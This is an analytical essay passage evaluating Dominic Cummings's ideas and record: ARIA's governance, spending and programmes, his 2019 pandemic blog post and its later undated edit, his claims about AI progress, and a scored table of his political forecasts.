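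ARIA matches the proposal closely, more so than Cummings expected. He told the committee that the Bill contained too many restrictions and that he was "not confident" about the result. He feared an agency that "sort of half happens", which he thought would be worse than none. Flanagan had predicted that scientists would "recapture" the agency. But the officials who set ARIA up gave it what Phillips calls an "empty business case", with no list of programmes and no fixed number of directors. When ministers named Gur in 2022, Cummings tweeted that the agency was something "left/right/remain/leave can all support". Wilson's *The long shadow of Dominic Cummings might just start an invention boom* quotes the tweet. ARIA had not yet funded anything, so Cummings was praising only the appointment.

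Disclosure is the most disputed part of the design. The MP Carol Monaghan asked Cummings how "extreme freedom" would avoid "extreme cronyism". He replied that Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had handed out about 2 per cent of American GDP, often on a handshake, and that Congress later found no corruption. That figure is too high, since the project cost about $2 billion in total, under 1 per cent of one year's output. One general's honesty in wartime is also weak evidence about a permanent agency in peacetime. Cummings's stronger argument was that heavy procurement rules had not kept cronyism out of the American defence industry.

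ARIA calls itself the most transparent research funder in Britain. It publishes summaries of its funded projects, and ARIA (2026) lists planned purchases down to a £35,000 contract for transcription software. But ARIA publishes voluntarily, so it decides what to release. Someone making a freedom of information request could ask for material that no funder volunteers, such as the arguments against a project it later funded.

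Freeman, who as a minister helped take the idea through Parliament, said that ARIA's leaders must explain their strategy to select committees (Grove 2026, *Amid funding discord, how will we know if Aria is hitting the right notes?*). The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee had already heard from the chair and chief executive in November 2024, as had a House of Commons committee in September 2025.

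### Programmes started, changed and paused

ARIA spent little in its first two years. Its spending rose from £30.7 million in 2024–25 to £152.3 million in 2025–26, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). By March 2026 it had 86 staff, 15 programmes and research agreements worth £514 million. It spent about £32 million less than Parliament had authorised for the year, and says it does not try to spend up to its limit because directors move money as results come in.

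One example is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that set out to find mathematical ways of guaranteeing that an AI system will stay within agreed limits when it runs something like a power grid. ARIA redirected the programme in November 2025. The agency describes the change as "pivoting elements" of it towards the technical foundations and tools that later approaches will need. ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, said the agency had revised its AI work because of the extraordinary speed of progress in the field.

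A conventional grant would probably have held the teams to their submitted plan, even as advances in AI made it outdated. Cummings wanted a funder that could change course, and here ARIA did. But to an outsider, a sensible change of course looks much like a failing programme with a new description. It would be possible to tell them apart if ARIA had written down beforehand what result would make it stop the programme. Later, it will matter whether people who build AI systems use the tools.

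Steven Chu, the physicist who set up the American energy research agency ARPA-E, told Grove that his managers reviewed projects every quarter and stopped funding those that stalled, without holding it against the scientists. ARIA expects two-thirds of its projects to fail, so it should be ending many of them early. It would be useful to know how many it has ended and how soon.

Other programmes have grown. In February 2026 ARIA announced £50 million for a laboratory where start-ups can test new AI hardware, doubling its investment in cheaper computing. It is also paying for 12 nine-month projects to test whether AI systems can plan and run experiments by themselves. Work on its first programme in "collective flourishing", about tools to help societies make hard decisions, has paused because the director is on extended leave. This is a drawback of building a funder around individuals rather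 than committees.

ARIA is free to back odd ideas, including ones that other people want stopped. It has put £57 million into studying whether geoengineering, deliberate intervention in the climate, is feasible. ETC Group's *ARIA* (2026) objects that the outdoor experiments breach international moratoria, and that ARIA need not use peer review at all. Dropping compulsory peer review was central to Cummings's proposal, but his argument for dropping it concerns projects that might waste money and does little to address fears that a project might do harm.

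### American partners and a conflict of interest

In May 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into £50 million that ARIA had committed to American technology and venture capital firms. Some of ARIA's "activation partners", which help researchers start companies and build prototypes, are American. At a Lords hearing on 8 September, the former science minister Paul Drayson told ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, that they might become "acquisition partners", passing the best of ARIA's inventions to foreign investors. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), Fisher replied that these investors know how to turn science into companies, and that they must set up in Britain and spend the money there. She also said it matters more that a company "doesn't die" than where its investment comes from.

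ARIA's published terms support her on where the work happens. Partners must carry out all contracted activity in Britain, and ARIA puts no capital into their venture funds. Drayson's concern was who will own a successful company in ten years, which the terms do not settle. Cummings's own example illustrates that concern. He told MPs that DeepMind, the London AI company, had to go to California for its first money because British funders did not think that way. Google bought the company in 2014.

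Two days before the hearing, Clifford had resigned as chair. Officials had learned on 31 July that he planned to join the American AI company Anthropic, and had agreed that he could do both jobs if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit his new employer. After the news became public on 2 September, Chi Onwurah, writing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford resigned within days but agreed to stay until 6 November while ministers looked for a successor. In a letter to Onwurah, the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), barred any partnership between ARIA and Anthropic in the meantime.

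Officials had approved the arrangement, and outside pressure ended it. The case bears on Monaghan's question because Cummings's safeguard against cronyism was to choose the leaders very carefully, and careful choice cannot prevent a good appointee from later taking another job. None of this shows that Clifford misused his position.

### What would count as success

Adoption alone does not show that the proposal was good, and Fisher told the Lords that ARIA "still has to prove its existence".

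Gur said that one breakthrough on the scale of ChatGPT or the weight-loss drug Ozempic would justify the whole investment. Even a well-run agency could easily fail to produce one. Suppose each programme has a 1 in 20 chance of such a success, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 fail is 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 per cent. With 60 programmes it falls to about 5 per cent. The 1 in 20 figure is invented, but the example shows why Phillips thinks the small budget is ARIA's greatest risk. He compares £400 million a year to the budget of a single DARPA office, and fears that people will look back after ten years unable to tell whether the idea was wrong or the agency funded too few programmes.

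Until then ARIA is tracking new research communities, new technologies and flows of capital. Its deputy chief executive, Pippy James, counted 15 new companies by February 2026, and another nine that had opened a British headquarters after dealing with the agency. One partner's training scheme has led to 26 companies, which have raised £7.5 million in total. That averages under £300,000 each, enough to start a business but not to show that it will last. Chu also used private investment as his early measure, and ARPA-E's projects attracted $1.8 billion between 2009 and 2016. Such investment is a sign of promise, but some investors might have funded the same work without a public agency.

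Kealey asks the same question about DARPA, whether it pushed technology "faster than it would otherwise have gone." He notes that Paul Baran in America and Donald Davies in Britain had each worked out packet switching, the method underlying the internet, without ARPA. The best reply is that Davies worked in a British government laboratory and that ARPA built the large network. No one can test what would have happened without ARPA, and DARPA has resisted the kind of audit that might have helped.

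ARIA says that one team built a battery for Arctic sensors in three months, and that this might have taken up to four years with ordinary funding, but nobody tried the same project with ordinary funding for comparison. ARIA could still collect better evidence by tracking both the applicants it funded and those it narrowly rejected, and recording what each group achieved and who else funded the work.

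The Act lets a minister close the agency without new legislation after ten years, so somebody will have to judge it in about 2033. Phillips would leave the assessment to former DARPA directors and technologists such as Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, because he thinks management consultants would look for tidy processes. He is probably right about the consultants, but Hassabis is already one of ARIA's advisers and former DARPA directors have reason to think well of the model, so the panel would also need someone like Kealey.

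## Warnings and forecasts on pandemics, AI and politics

Cummings's best-known claim to foresight concerns pandemics. On 25 May 2020 he held a press conference at Downing Street to explain why he had gone to his father's property in Durham during the lockdown. In a prepared statement quoted in the New Statesman (2020), he said he had warned of pandemics for years, and had written in 2019 "about the possible threat of coronaviruses and the urgent need for planning". There is good evidence that he had warned of pandemics, poor evidence that he had named coronaviruses, and mixed evidence that he had called for planning.

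### What the 2019 post said

Cummings was referring to a post of 4 March 2019, which is mostly a quotation. In his own introduction, which Lowry (2020) reproduced, he wrote that the supposedly most secure biological laboratories posed "an unacceptable risk of causing a disastrous pandemic". He added that experiments on viruses that could kill many millions had been paused and were about to resume in such laboratories.

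Cummings took his evidence from Lynn Klotz's *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019), which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had published a week earlier. Klotz examined 749 incidents that American laboratories reported to a federal programme between 2009 and 2015, and found that 79 per cent involved human error, such as needle pricks and dropped containers. Better buildings would therefore not stop pathogens from escaping. Klotz was most worried about a strain of bird flu that researchers had altered to spread through the air between mammals. He cited an estimate that such a virus had about a 20 per cent chance of escaping from at least one of ten laboratories over ten years, and thought an escape had perhaps a 15 per cent chance of starting a pandemic. Multiplying the two gives about a 3 per cent chance of a pandemic per decade. Cummings's own warnings rarely include a probability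 and a time period.

Some readers have credited Cummings with Klotz's words. The Common Reader's *Why I wonder what exactly Dominic Cummings said about pandemics* attributes to him a sentence about bird flu research that could "kill human beings on a vast scale". Greg Clark, who chaired the MPs' hearing in May 2021, read the same words to Cummings as a warning from his blog. Cummings didn't point out that Klotz had written them, though he said that he, "like many people, had talked about this before". His own contribution was to see that the article mattered, publicise it and propose new institutions that "incentivise hard thinking about avoiding disasters".

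About ten months before the Covid-19 pandemic began, Cummings warned in a blog post of a pandemic started by a laboratory accident. Whether Covid-19 started that way is still disputed. If it passed to people from animals, the post was right about the size of the danger but wrong about its source.

### The added passage

The original post did not mention coronaviruses. On 14 April 2020, the day he returned to work at Downing Street according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*, Cummings added a passage from Klotz's article. The passage, which Full Fact reprinted, describes several laboratory failures that American government auditors had collected. In one, two researchers in China caught SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, from samples that still contained live virus. They infected other people, and one person died in 2004. The Press Association searched everything else Cummings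 had published online before 2020 for "coronavirus" and "Sars" and found neither.

An unnamed No10 source told the BBC's Faisal Islam that the original post had linked to Klotz's article, which did discuss SARS. That is true, and the original post also quoted other parts of the article.

Rationalist readers argued in 2021 over whether the edit was dishonest. One defender said that Cummings had quoted a report covering about eight diseases, cut some of them for length, and later restored the warning that had come true, to show that specialists had been giving it all along. The defender thought Cummings should have marked the addition, but that hardly anyone would object if a friend did the same. A critic replied by quoting the press conference and remained unconvinced that Cummings was "extremely committed to truth-seeking". The defender then distinguished seeking the truth from telling it,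 and conceded that Cummings does not always tell it.

Klotz's article doesn't support the defence very well. It mentions SARS once, as an example of what happens when a laboratory fails to kill a sample, and never suggests that a coronavirus might cause the next pandemic. Someone who read the whole article in March 2019 would have come away worried about flu. A date beside the edit would have made it harmless, but journalists who followed Cummings's pointer to a 2019 post would have found an undated passage on SARS added only six weeks earlier. The distinction between seeking and telling doesn't excuse the missing date, because his statement was about when he had known something, and the public could judge his foresight only by the dates.

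Klotz's article is about keeping viruses inside laboratories and does not cover testing, quarantine or hospital supplies after a virus escapes. Cummings's call for new institutions could include that work, but it was so general that even an official who agreed with it could not have used it to decide what to buy.

### Whether the warning guided him in 2020

Cummings was unusually well placed to act on his own warning. He told the House of Commons committees that he texted the health secretary, Matt Hancock, on 25 January 2020 to ask how far Hancock had investigated preparations "for something terrible like Ebola or a flu pandemic". Hancock replied that the department had full plans and regularly updated them. Cummings answered "Great", said that what he was reading about flu preparations worried him, and did not follow up.

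He told the MPs that this was "sort of tragic" for someone who had written so often about red teams. He was running such teams on other subjects at the time. He said that if outside experts had spent one Saturday at the end of January going through the documents with him, they would have found the claims of readiness "completely hollow". No10 found this out only in late February. He spent little of his time on the virus in January and less than half in the first part of February, when he was also dealing with a high-speed railway, a cabinet reshuffle and the reform of government procurement. In the last ten days of February he spent more than 90 per cent of his time on it.

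His apology is candid, but it counts against the value of the 2019 post, because he had the right general worry and a method for checking it but accepted a minister's assurance. In his defence, he said that health agencies across the West were not warning of the danger, but Clark pointed out that the World Health Organization had declared an international emergency on 30 January. Cummings also said that Taiwan's government acted around New Year out of fear left over from SARS, which suggests that a bad experience did more to prepare a country than reading about the risk.

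His record improves in March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, its November 2025 report on how Britain's governments took decisions, praised his analysis of the country's predicament in mid-March and his "commendable action in bringing about a change in government strategy". This is strong evidence, because the report is otherwise scathing about him. But the Inquiry was praising his analysis of a crisis that was already under way, about seven weeks after his text to Hancock.

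The Inquiry also called Cummings "a destabilising influence" whose behaviour contributed to a culture of fear and distrust in No10. It found that he used misogynistic language, helped bring about the departure of the cabinet secretary, Mark Sedwill, and probably broke the rule that special advisers must not manage the civil service. Markson (2025) reported in *Covid Inquiry* that the Inquiry laid most of the blame for the culture on Cummings and Johnson, though it said other senior people had behaved badly too. Cummings had told MPs that his authority to change things in Downing Street was "extremely limited". The Inquiry found that he tried to take key decisions that were the prime minister's to make, and that Johnson was content with this. Both accounts could be accurate, since an adviser may influence a decision on lockdown but lack the authority to change how Downing Street works.

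The Inquiry found that Sedwill's removal left some civil servants less confident about challenging others, and that louder voices drowned out the rest in No10, where Cummings was the leading adviser. Both problems make it harder for an office to find its mistakes. The findings therefore bear on Cummings's ideas as well as his manners, because his main criticism of government is that it hides its errors, and he has written about correcting them.

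### AI

Cummings's interest in computing goes back at least to the 2013 essay, which included it in a syllabus for future leaders, and in January 2020 he advertised for data scientists. The syllabus and the advertisement show early attention to the field, but they are not forecasts, because neither states what AI will be able to do by a given year.

His fullest recent statement is *AI and power* (30 October 2026), a long post for paying subscribers with a free opening. He wrote it after a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he talked to people in and around the leading AI companies. He begins with the night of 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, many of them important and long unsolved. The day after they were published, he found nothing about them in the New York Times, the BBC, the Financial Times or the Times. A few weeks earlier, he writes,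 pundits, professors and officials were still calling AI a fake and a scam. He thinks much of the political and academic elite moved its hostility from Donald Trump to technology and then to AI.

The best check on this attack is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), in which Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, compared published forecasts with 18 months of results. In a survey from December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7 per cent chance of this by the end of 2027, which would get a poor Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds. He also expected AI to score 32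 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but it had scored 94 per cent by September.

Cummings is therefore right that most experts were too slow. Todd gives an example of the scorn Cummings describes. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But most of the people Todd scored did expect AI to improve and misjudged the speed. The press was not completely silent either. On 7 October the Economist, which is not on Cummings's list, published an article on OpenAI's results.

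Todd's comparison is also awkward for Cummings because superforecasters, who have the best records in the kind of tournaments he wanted leaders to excel at, underestimated AI progress most, along with the general public. The leaders of AI companies did best and were only slightly too optimistic. A forecaster would have done well over this period to talk to people at those companies, as Cummings did, although those people profit from the belief that progress is fast and may not stay so accurate. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, which partly explains how a minister could overlook what was happening in mathematics.

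The post doesn't provide enough evidence to place Cummings in this ranking. He writes that "in the spring it was clear another new phase was imminent", but here he is recalling a forecast, and both "phase" and "imminent" are vague. Todd could identify his own errors because he had published percentages and dates.

Cummings expects more destruction than the optimists do, and thinks attempts by the "old regimes" to regulate AI will "probably generally do more harm than good". He hopes AI will speed up regime change, because he believes the old regimes are driving their countries towards violence and war. He warns readers that his views are "highly incoherent" and that he sympathises with people who are very hostile to each other.

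The prediction about destruction is a warning rather than a forecast, because it has no date and he doesn't say which optimists he means. His doubt about regulation follows from his diagnosis of government, since officials who can't share files or check a pandemic plan will probably write bad rules for a technology that changes every few months. This argument is serious, but it would be stronger with an example of a rule and the harm it did. It is also in tension with the warning. The more destructive AI is, the more dangerous it is to leave the companies unregulated, so a clumsy rule may still be better than none. Cummings could reply that the regulators should be replaced first, but replacing a state takes years even when it goes well, and by his own account AI is moving in months.

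### Politics

Cummings's political forecasts are easier to check. He made several in October 2025, when the campaign group Looking for Growth interviewed him in front of an audience at the O2 in London. Evans reported them for the Spectator in *Dominic Cummings*. Cummings said that "if Labour keeps losing voters to the Greens", Keir Starmer "will be got rid of next year". He also said that a general election was unlikely before 2029, because MPs would put off "the nightmare that's coming to them".

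Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, acknowledging that he had lost the support of his MPs (Irish Examiner, *Andy Burnham sworn in as Labour MP as Starmer resigns*, 2026). Newsday's *Starmer announces he'll resign as UK prime minister* (2026) reported that his party had forced him out after losing voter support. Andy Burnham succeeded him on 20 July (Knox, *Andy Burnham appointed Britain's new prime minister*, 2026).

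The table sets these beside two earlier forecasts that went wrong and the warning of violence.

| Claim | When he made it | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic control of immigration would send Nigel Farage into retirement | An expectation he recalled in 2023 | Farage's party, Reform UK, led the polls by October 2025 | Wrong |
| Donald Trump would make the Wuhan laboratory theory a massive issue in the 2020 election | Spring 2020, made public in May 2021 | It did not become one, as he admitted | Wrong |
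| Starmer would lose office in 2026 if Labour kept losing voters to the Greens | October 2025 | He resigned, and Burnham replaced him in July 2026 | Right about the event and the year |
| No general election before 2029 | October 2025 | Labour changed prime minister without one | Open until the end of 2028 |
| Serious violence is possible in Britain | 2025 | He gave no deadline or threshold | Cannot be marked |

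The forecast about Starmer is the clearest success, and Cummings made it publicly about eight months before the resignation. It was conditional on Labour continuing to lose voters to the Greens, and would have been void otherwise. Newsday's explanation for the resignation, lost voter support, is broader than the one Cummings gave. The forecast was also fairly safe, because Britain changed prime minister in four of the ten calendar years from 2016 to 2025, which alone suggests a chance of around 40 per cent for 2026, and Starmer was already unpopular. Cummings gave no probability. If he had said 80 per cent, his Brier score would have been 0.04, compared with 0.36 if he had said 40 per cent (lower is better).

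The forecast about the election has held so far, even though a new prime minister might have wanted a mandate of his own. It is also close to what would normally happen, because the law does not require an election until summer 2029 and governments that expect to lose usually wait.

The error about Farage matters more than the others because it concerns what Brexit would do to British politics, and Cummings had directed the campaign for it. Ministers gained control over immigration from the EU and then let total immigration rise to a record, so his defenders could say that voters never got what he thought would calm them. But he had long argued that Westminster ignores voters, so he should have doubted a forecast that depended on Westminster using its new powers as voters wished. By October 2025 he was telling the audience at the O2 that Farage had "a huge opportunity" if he recruited the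 right people.

Both errors are public because Cummings disclosed them, which is to his credit. Nobody can tell how many other private forecasts he made or how they turned out, so a success he first mentioned after the event would deserve little weight.

Two other statements from that evening don't belong in a tally. He said that Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, would be "got rid of after the May elections". This forecast has no end date, so it can come true but never strictly fail, and counting claims like it would inflate his score. He also said "it could be" that the Conservative Party would have "essentially closed down" within a year. The words "could be" commit him to almost nothing, and "essentially closed down" could describe a party that still has MPs.

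The warning of violence has the same weakness, with much more at stake. Riots spread through English towns in the summer of 2024, so a similar outbreak might confirm Cummings's 2025 warning or might only continue that unrest. He could turn the warning into a forecast by specifying a year and either a number of deaths or a deployment of troops.

Cummings bases these warnings on a theory of history. He told the audience that the fall of the expert is part of a cycle of revolutions that recurs every 50 or 70 years. The winners of the Napoleonic wars rebuilt Europe, their institutions stopped working and revolutions followed in 1848. He thinks the institutions founded after 1945 are now going the same way. But the 1848 revolutions came 33 years after the peace of 1815, and he gave his talk 80 years after 1945. With intervals that vary this much, the theory is little help in predicting when the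 next revolution will come.
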